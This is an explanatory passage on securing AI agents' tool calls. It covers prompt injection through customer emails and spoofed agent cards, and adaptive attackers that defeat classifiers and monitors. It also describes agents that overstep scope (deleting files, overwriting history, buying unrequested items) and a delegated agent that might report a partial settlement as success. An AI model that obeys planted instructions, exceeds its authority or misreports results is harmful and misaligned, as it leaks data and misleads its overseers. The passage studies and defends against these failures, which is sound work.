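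Suppose the company now gives its assistant a `read_inbox` tool and lets it answer customers' questions about their bills. Each change is reasonable on its own, but the assistant can then read the accounts, read text from strangers and send email. Boyd asks a genuine question about an invoice and adds a line telling any AI system to include the other customers' hourly rates in its answer.

To keep Ames's data private, the host can start a separate run for each email, with a credential that can read only that customer's records. The assistant then has nothing of Ames's to reveal when it replies to Boyd. This works better than the usual precaution, a list of approved recipients, which doesn't help because Boyd is a customer and the assistant is supposed to reply. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) demonstrates the same gap with a rule that checks a message's destination and approves it even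 though it contains a secret.

The three conditions cover only data theft. A planted instruction to cancel an invoice can work without access to private data or a way to send data out, as long as the AI system has a tool that cancels invoices.

### What the defences cost

A defence that blocked every call would stop every attack, so a useful comparison of defences counts both the attacks that succeed and the ordinary tasks the agent still completes. AgentDojo measures both, using 97 tasks in simulated services such as banking and travel booking, and 629 test cases that pair a task with an attacker's goal. Its standard attacks use fixed wording, but a real attacker can see what failed and try again.

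*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added an adaptive attacker. Over six rounds, a language model proposes a planted text, is told only how often it worked, and revises it. The table gives results for three of AgentDojo's four task groups, with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, as the agent.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
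|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| Reminder | Restates the user's request around the results | 68% | 39% | 40% |
| PIGuard | A classifier screens out results that look like injections | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| DataFilter | A language model cleans the results | 65% | 13% | 33% |
| Progent | Rules derived from the request limit the tool calls | 63% | 8% | 8% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then a model judges any departures | 49% | 3% | 6% |
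| ROPE | Accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before any result arrives | 26% | 0% | 0% |

The adaptive attacks sometimes do worse than the fixed ones because Ma and colleagues required each new text to differ from the texts it was based on. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so its good results need independent confirmation.

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack in testing but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that average attack success across defences on a small open model rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when attackers adapted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against reminders and against markers that set off untrusted text, though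 both defences had looked promising in early tests.

### Filters

A filter has to recognise an injection from its text alone, which is hard because harmless results also contain instructions, such as to log in before checking out or to pay an invoice within 30 days. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated AgentDojo's published results for GPT-4o on 76 tasks. A classifier cut attack success from 45.7% to 7.9%, but also cut completed tasks from 67.1% to 42.1%.

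Checking a model's output with ordinary code can be more dependable than relying on a model to judge its input. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on more than 20,000 attacks meant to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked the outgoing text. But such a check suits passwords better than hourly rates, because Ames's rate belongs in Ames's invoice, and the same number in a reply to Boyd might be Boyd's own rate.

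Google trains Gemini to resist prompt injections and adds further layers of defense, including classifiers, removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation.

### Training the model, and where the newest models stand

Developers also train models on examples of injections so that they learn to ignore them, which has helped a great deal. Ma and colleagues' fixed attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, and their adaptive attacks about 2% of the time. The model completed 70% of the tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5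 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition.

The success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk, because an attacker can send a hundred emails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%, so some situations are probably much harder to attack than others. The success rate also varies with the interface. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it controlled a screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With extra safeguards,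 the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%.

Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding recent test, in which 16 cooperating agents attacked each of 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 attempts per task. The agents shared notes and a ranking of their best attack texts. They always tried to trigger a harmless but irrelevant call, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. Reluctance to do damage therefore didn't protect the target model, which had to recognise that the request hadn't come from the user.

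| Model under attack | Tasks that withstood 150 attempts | Tasks that withstood all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open weights) | 1% | 1% |

These attackers were copies of Gemini 4 Argon. When the three older Gemini models were the attackers, Argon withstood 150 attempts on every task. A good score may therefore last only until attackers get a better model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

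Real attackers would usually have a harder time, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model and gave their attackers a detailed score after every attempt. In a separate trial with those defences on and mostly harmful goals, a weaker attacker succeeded on 6 of 80 tasks against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. The study includes no Claude or GPT models, and it doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks the models complete. Still, a company that connects an open-weight model to its inbox should assume that a determined attacker can control the model's next call.

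### Marking a run as exposed

If planted text may get through, the host can at least record when the model has read outside content. In the simplest version, the host marks a run as exposed as soon as a result contains any. From then on, the host blocks calls that could send data out or change important records, or asks a person to approve them. The mark stays until the run ends, since the host can't tell which part of the text influenced a given call.

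*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a more general system that labels each message. After each message, the conversation's label becomes the stricter of its old label and the new message's. Every call the model then makes inherits the conversation's label, and each tool has rules for which labels it accepts. Tool descriptions have labels too, so the system can treat a description from an unknown server as untrusted.

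Under this scheme, the order of the work affects what the host blocks. If the assistant reads the inbox first, Boyd's email taints the run and the host blocks all three invoices, including the two that have nothing to do with Boyd. If it issues the invoices before reading the inbox, the host blocks none of them. In long runs, the same caution leads to what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion", where every piece of data eventually has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

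*Bounded Agents* (2026) measured how much strict rules outside the model can reduce task completion. Attackers stole no data, even when they were assumed to control the model completely. But the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions.

Labelling individual values preserves more of the assistant's usefulness than labelling the whole run. ROPE takes this approach, so it might let the assistant summarise Boyd's email but block a payment to an account number that appears only there. In Ma and colleagues' test, an agent using ROPE completed 60% of tasks, compared with 67% for the undefended agent.

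### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, settles which calls the agent will make before any untrusted text arrives. It builds on a 2023 proposal of Willison's to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an example much like this one. An employee writes: "Boyd has emailed a new billing address. Send the November invoice there." The planning model turns this into a short program:

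```
email = get_latest_email(customer="Boyd")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the new billing address in this email",
    email, output_type=EmailAddress)
invoice = get_invoice(customer="Boyd", month="November")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=invoice)
```

1. The planning model sees the employee's request but never the email. It writes the program in a restricted form of Python.
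2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the calls. When it fetches the email, it tags the text with its source and with who may read it.
3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so planted text can't make it call anything. The interpreter gives the address the same tags as the email it came from.
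4. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". The policy for `send_email` might allow addresses that the employee typed or that are already in the company's records.
5. This address came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the employee. The planning model never learns what the email contained.

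Willison's original proposal had the two models but not the tags. Planted text couldn't add a call to the plan, but it could still change the address, so the invoice would have gone to the attacker. The tags prevent this, provided someone has written the right policies.

Programs with conditions have a further gap. Suppose the plan is to cancel an invoice if Boyd's email shows that the order was withdrawn. The email determines whether `cancel_invoice` is called, even though nothing from the email appears in the call's arguments. CaMeL's strict mode tracks this kind of influence, but its normal mode doesn't. *Agent Data Injection Attacks* tested planted false data on agents using GPT-5.2. Strict mode stopped every attack, while the other defences let through between 22.2% and 50.0%, with normal mode at 23.1%.

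Studies disagree on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* gives the original result as 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other groups found much worse results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which used an adapted version of the published code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks. Ma and colleagues measured a drop from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 77% to 53% with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. The planning model has to write a correct program without seeing any data, so better models should lose less. The adapted versions may also have introduced faults. With GPT-5.4-mini, Progent did better than CaMeL, completing 74% of tasks, and adaptive attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 1.8% for CaMeL.

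Whether it is worth giving up many tasks for security depends on how often attackers try. In the earlier example, the assistant saves 4 euros per run, and a leak of the customer list costs 50,000 euros. Suppose one run in 100 contains an attempt to steal the list, and a filter that blocks no legitimate tasks lets 1% of attempts succeed. The expected loss is 5 euros per run, more than the assistant saves. A design that stopped every attempt but completed only half the runs would still save 2 euros per run. If only one run in 1,000 contained an attempt, the filter would be better, with a net saving of 3.50 euros per run.

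A policy in CaMeL applies to one call at a time, just before the call runs. It can't easily express a rule about the whole run, such as "email finance only after all three invoices have gone out", and it may refuse the last call after the others have taken effect. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before anything runs. It converts the planning model's program into a diagram of every state the program could reach and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes that path to the model, which repairs the program. The diagram allows for more repetitions of a loop than would occur, so the check can reject some safe programs.

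### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot do

A fixed plan can leave values open, such as an amount or an address to read from a file, but it must specify the actions in advance. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user's request leaves to outside text.

| The user specifies | Invoicing example | Fixed attacks that succeed with no defence | Adaptive attacks that succeed against PIGuard |
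|---|---|---|---|
| The action and all its values | "Invoice Ames for 1,200 euros" | 43% | 17% |
| The action only | "Invoice Ames for the hours in this file" | 64% | 31% |
| Neither | "Do whatever Ames asks in this email" | 88% | 54% |

The agent was again GPT-4o-mini, and the bottom row is based on only 24 attack cases. The pattern still makes sense, because when the user has asked the agent to follow the instructions in an email, a planted request looks just like part of the task.

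Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, which makes defences that plan ahead look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that all require it, in shopping, software projects and daily life. For example, a shop may ask for a code that it has just emailed, or a colleague's message may contain the actual assignment. CaMeL let no attack through, but it completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models. In a simpler defence, a model reads the request and chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this cut attack success to 6.5% without reducing task completion. On AgentDyn it completed only 8% of tasks, compared with 53% for the undefended agent, because it had removed tools that the tasks turned out to need.

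Defences that allow the plan to change did better, though unevenly. Ma and colleagues ran several of them on AgentDyn's tasks with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed | Adaptive attacks that succeed on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 47% | 59% |
| DataFilter | 65% | 42% | 37% |
| Progent | 63% | 7% | 13% |
| DRIFT | 49% | 18% | 8% |
| ROPE | 60% | 43% | 3% |

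Progent was very effective on AgentDojo but is nearly useless here. Li and colleagues found that its rules became less accurate as the number of tools grew, until they blocked almost everything the agent needed. With ROPE, the agent kept most of its usefulness on this model but lost more on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it fell from 37% without a defense to 25%. Another system, *Kairos* (2026), completed 52% of AgentDyn's tasks with GPT-4o without an attack, almost as many as the undefended agent. Under attack, it completed 37%, compared with 56% for the undefended agent.

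A fixed plan suits the invoicing run, because the instruction names the customers, the month and the recipient of the summary, but it doesn't suit "Deal with the billing inbox". The company could split that job into two runs. In the first, a model without tools turns each email into a form with the customer's name, an invoice number and one of five types of request. An employee or a fixed rule picks the requests to carry out, and a second run plans from the forms for those requests without seeing the emails. Boyd can still submit a false request for a correction, but can't get the assistant to do anything outside the five types.

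## Asking a person before or during a call

An employee who picks requests from those forms decides what the company wants done, which a schema or filter can't do. An agent may also need a person to supply a missing fact, such as which of Cole's two addresses is current, or to do something software can't, such as counting boxes in a warehouse. The agent can use a tool call to reach a person for any of these purposes.

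### A person behind the call

The simplest arrangement involves only the host. When the model requests `create_invoice`, the host shows the user the request and sends it on only if the user agrees. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends but doesn't require that a person always be able to deny a call and that hosts display the arguments before sending it.

Sometimes only the server can see that there is a question to ask. Suppose finance has promised Ames a 10% discount. The assistant requests an invoice for 1,080 euros, but the accounts show 1,200 euros of work. Since July 2026, the server can return this instead of refusing the call:

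```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "approve_exception": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Ames's recorded work is 1,200 EUR. Invoice 1,080 EUR?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {"approve": {"type": "boolean"}},
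            "required": ["approve"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "eyJzdGVwIjoxfQ"
  }
}
```

The host puts the question to the user and sends the original call again under a new `id`, with two additions to its parameters:

```
"inputResponses": {
  "approve_exception": {"action": "accept", "content": {"approve": true}}
},
"requestState": "eyJzdGVwIjoxfQ"
```

`requestState` contains whatever the server needs to resume the call, so any copy of the server can finish it, and no connection has to stay open while the user thinks. A server may ask a question only while it is handling a request. Model Context Protocol explains that every question therefore traces back to something the user or their agent started.

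The server cannot verify from the host's response that a person answered, because a host that accepts everything automatically would send the same `"approve": true`. If discounts need a manager's consent, the server should get it through the manager's own login. The server also has to check that the second call matches what the user saw. Otherwise, a user could approve 1,080 euros and the second call could submit 10,800.

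To assign a job to a person, the company could build a `request_stock_count` tool that adds an entry to a warehouse employee's list and returns the number the employee types in. The employee may take hours to answer, far longer than a host normally waits. With an MCP extension called Tasks, the server can immediately return a handle, which the host uses to check on the job or cancel it.

If the host forbids an agent to take an action, the agent could still email a person and persuade them to take it, as Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI. The invoicing assistant has no refund tool, but if it emails finance "Please refund Ames 1,200 euros", somebody may issue the refund, and the host's log would show only a permitted email.

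### Why ask at all

Approval can catch a call that is valid but unwanted. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The ticket request could pass schema validation, but the user would have refused it immediately.

Approval also makes someone answerable. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for any uncompensated harm an agent directly causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. They also warn that a party can be held responsible for something it couldn't reasonably have prevented. An employee who clicks through hundreds of prompts a day is close to that position, even though the log has their name next to every call.

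### What people do with the prompts

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Users accepted 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they have something worth reading.

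Many users skip some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. These users may still be watching the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

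Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with repeated prompts wearing down attention. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so developers at work may well be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the classifier as part of Claude Code.

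Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that better approval prompts help. In their study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each used one of four kinds of prompt and together made 960 decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file. The request itself looks normal because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

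| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which would keep people alert, so a company where one request in a thousand is unsafe should expect worse results.

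Poor approval prompts also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` allows everything in that script to run without seeing which files it will change.

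Reading more doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot.

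### Two hundred prompts or six

Suppose the company's assistant makes 200 calls a day and an employee spends 15 seconds approving each one, for a total of 50 minutes. If only six of the calls are irreversible and the host requests approval only for those, the total falls to 90 seconds. Even at 33 seconds per call, the median time for Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, the employee would finish in under three and a half minutes.

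People might catch more of the irreversible mistakes if they were asked less often. Suppose, as a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, that people refuse 17% of dangerous calls during the first 50 prompts of a sitting and 5% after that. They would refuse an average of 8% over 200 prompts, compared with 17% over only six. Both rates are far too low for approval to be the only safeguard.

The narrower rule lets several kinds of error through:

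- A reversible mistake that nobody notices. The company can restore an invoice that the assistant wrongly cancelled, but only if someone finds out.
- A leak through a read, such as a web search that reveals Ames's unpaid debt.
- An irreversible call that the host has put in the wrong group. This could happen to `send_email` if the host relied on the MCP hint for destructive tools.
- A harmless-looking step that makes a later call harmful. The host would ask before sending `report.csv` but not when the agent copied the raw rows into it.

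MCP's users disagree about how much risk information a host needs. About a year after the hints appeared, Model Context Protocol reported that developers who build autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while enterprises want more risk labels than the protocol has. At the time, no host displayed the hints in its approval prompts. The two groups probably have different work in mind. Version control can reverse most changes that a coding agent makes in a sandbox, but a sandbox can't recall an invoice that a customer has already received.

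### Plans, limits and standing rules

The user can approve a plan once instead of approving each call, such as a plan for three invoices with their amounts and then one email to finance. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than single calls. But a plan protects the user only if the host compares every later call with it, and it doesn't suit tasks where the agent has to work out each step as it goes. For long tasks, a few checks along the way may work better than one at the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming at intermediate points cut the time 48 participants took by 13.5%, and 81% preferred it.

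A spending limit does not depend on the employee's attention. If the payment server blocks the assistant from spending more than 5,000 euros a day in total, the assistant can lose at most 5,000 euros a day. The limit does not prevent mistakes below that amount, such as paying 1,200 euros to the wrong supplier.

Users can also write standing rules, though these rules may decide few cases in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a scripted, simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

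| How the participants gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 60% | 18 |
| A model passed some actions to them | 54% | 10 |
| They set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action | 40% | 10.9 |

Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked them about an action they had not requested, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. Yan's comparison is imperfect because people with rules saw only the actions they had set to "ask", but it is some evidence that fewer prompts do not automatically lead to more careful answers. Participants felt about equally in control under all three systems.

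Yan suggests narrower rules, such as ones limited to one recipient or a maximum amount, and a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. A host could propose such a rule after several similar approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A tired user might accept the proposed rule just as automatically.

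### Classifiers that replace most prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews calls in place of the user. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026 and, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's engineers describe the design as having three steps.

1. Ordinary code lets through reads, file edits inside the project and anything the user's narrower rules allow.
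2. A model gives a quick yes or no on every other call, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the model considers the call again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain planted instructions. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the host prompts the user.

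In the engineers' tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, or less than one a day for an assistant making 200 calls a day. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. There were only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

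Vague requests produce much higher error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an early test of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous requests, and most of the out-of-scope actions went through, many without reaching the classifier. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of request with three products, whose classifiers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own.

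Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that neither the request nor any tool result had stated. A human reviewer who hadn't written the request couldn't have known the rule either. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With the limits stated |
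|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger models did not consistently do better, but adding one sentence that stated the limits reduced both kinds of error. Agents also stopped proposing out-of-scope actions, with none in 384 new runs that included these sentences. The sentences were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real users will forget things. Still, the invoicing assistant's user could easily write "Issue one invoice each to Ames, Boyd and Cole, and change no existing invoices."

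When a classifier passes doubtful calls to a person, the person may approve many of the bad ones. In Yan's study, the reviewing model correctly sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Suppose a classifier flags 83% of bad calls and people approve 46% of those. Then 55% of bad calls go through, compared with 17% if the host blocks every flagged call. The 83% and 46% come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration. Still, it suggests blocking calls that look clearly harmful and asking the user only when the answer depends on something only the user knows, such as whether Ames really has a discount.

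### What a request has to show

For Ames's discounted invoice, a usable request might look like this:

```
Instruction   "Invoice Ames, Boyd and Cole for November's work"
Action        Issue an invoice to Ames for 1,080.00 EUR
Effect        Ames pays 120.00 EUR less than the recorded work
Reason        10% discount, in a message from finance [open]
Not known     Whether the discount applies to November
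Undo          Cancel within 10 minutes; later, bill the difference
Choices       Send | Don't send this invoice | Use no discounts today
```

The first five lines follow the principles behind Hossain and colleagues' prompt, which quotes the user's instruction, gives the exact action, describes the combined consequence of that action and the relevant history, links each claim to evidence, and notes any gaps. The host should fill in these lines from its log and the accounts, because an assistant that has misread the discount would describe the wrong invoice as correct, and the employee would have no way to tell. If any argument changes after the employee agrees, the host has to ask again.

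Even a good statement of the consequence can leave out too much. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the organised prompt, the same as with the plain log. The researchers suggest that such cases may need a diagram or a step-by-step account.

The last two lines reflect recommendations from Salerno and colleagues that prompts should say whether a user can reverse an action and offer separate choices for refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. If the only choices are "yes" and "no", an employee who rejects the discount on Ames's invoice may get the same question about Boyd's a minute later.

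## Passing work to other AI systems

A call can reach another AI system as well as ordinary software and people, sometimes without the assistant knowing it. For example, the assistant may call a `draft_reminder` tool with an invoice number. A model on the server writes a polite letter, and the server returns the text like any other result. In other cases, the call reaches an agent that accepts a task, works on it with its own tools, perhaps for weeks, and reports back.

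Suppose Ames is two months late paying the 1,200 euros for November, and the company uses a collection agency that runs such an agent. The assistant passes the debt to the agency's agent, which then writes to Ames, reads the replies and decides what to do next.

### The Agent2Agent protocol

MCP handles calls to tools. The main open standard for passing tasks between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and soon gave to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version came out in March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees MCP. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists over 150 supporting organisations and some uses in production, such as Huawei's phone assistant handing long jobs to agents inside apps. It doesn't include the number of tasks agents exchange, so it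 is unclear how much real work depends on A2A.

The exchange with the agency would go like this.

1. The agency publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. Each skill is a short description with tags and examples.
2. The assistant's host reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data.
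3. For a quick question, the agent can reply with a single message. Otherwise it opens a task with its own identifier.
4. The host follows the task by asking for its state from time to time, by keeping a connection open, or by giving the agency a web address for updates. The agency may deliver the same update twice, so the host has to recognise repeats.
5. The task ends, usually with an artifact, such as a report.

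The message might look like this:

```
{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-204",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Collect invoice inv_7f3k9q, 1,200 EUR, from Ames."}
    ]
  },
  "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}
}
```

Without the last setting, the call would stay open until the task ended or paused, and the host would time out long before Ames paid.

| State of the task | In the collection example |
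|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The agent has the job, or is writing to Ames |
| Input required | It has paused to ask whether Ames disputes the bill |
| Authorization required | It has paused because it may not waive the late fee by itself |
| Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | The task is over, and any further message to it causes an error |

### What the hand-over loses

A gateway can block a call to `create_invoice` outside office hours because the call includes the operation's name, but an A2A request has no field for the operation. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), published by AGNTCY, points out that the caller can't state which advertised skill it wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the text. AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could only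 narrow the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise a caller could give itself new rights by declaring them. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

The result is also vague. The agency's agent could mark its task "completed" after Ames pays, promises to pay, or ignores three letters. The accounting server, by contrast, returns an ID, `inv_7f3k9q`, that the host can use to look up the invoice.

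The agent may also understand the goal differently. The instruction "Collect 1,200 euros from Ames" leaves out that Ames is a good customer. An agent could get the money quickly by threatening a lawsuit, or settle for 700 euros and report success. An employee at the agency might make the same mistake, but the company could ask them how they planned to collect the money. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the host sees its card and the states of its task but not its tools, model or plan.

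The company can recover some of the lost precision by sending the permitted terms as structured data and requiring a report with fixed fields for the amount received, any discount and the date. It can then check its own bank account to confirm the payment without relying on the agency.

The host also needs to check the card itself. Ghumare describes two attacks on cards. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so the host sends Ames's details to a stranger. In the other, the attacker hides a prompt injection in the card's skill descriptions. A signature shows which key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. This prevents the copying attack if the host already knows the agency's key, but it doesn't protect against hostile text that the agency itself signed.

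### Whose authority the other agent uses

The easiest way to let the agency's agent read Ames's invoice is to give it the assistant's access token. The agency could then do everything the assistant can, including billing Boyd. If the agency's agent uses only its own credentials, it can't access the company's accounts, but it may become a confused deputy at the agency, where its credentials probably cover many clients' debts. A better arrangement is a new token for this one job, with fewer rights each time the work is handed over.

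| Who acts | What they may do |
|---|---|
| Employee | Read all accounts and agree any payment terms |
| Assistant | Read the invoices of Ames, Boyd and Cole, and agree to instalments |
| Agency's agent | Read Ames's unpaid invoice, and agree to at most three instalments before 31 March |
| Printing firm's agent | Read the address on Ames's invoice, once |

The servers have to enforce these limits. If the agency's agent merely tells the printing firm's agent to read only the address, the printing firm's agent still has all the access it was given.

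In A2A, an agent that lacks permission can pause its task. If the caller is itself an agent working for somebody, it can pause its own task too, and so on until the request reaches a person, who sees both the original goal and the action that needs permission. But A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Ghumare adds that the credential should be sent outside the chain of messages, since every agent along the chain could otherwise read it.

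AGNTCY's software can restrict which tools an agent may call, but it can't yet limit that permission to a single task. AGNTCY has published a sample of what a token for task-specific permission might contain: the person who gave the order, the agents acting for that person, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. No AGNTCY product issues such tokens today.

A record like that would show who acted for whom. If the agency's agent sent Ames an unlawful threat, the company could prove that it had authorised only a request for payment. Who owes Ames compensation would still depend on the law and on the contract between the two firms. Shavit and colleagues' principle that somebody should always be accountable is harder to satisfy here than with one agent, because each firm controls only part of the chain and can plausibly blame the other. The firms should agree which of them is responsible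 for what before the first task.

### One agent or several

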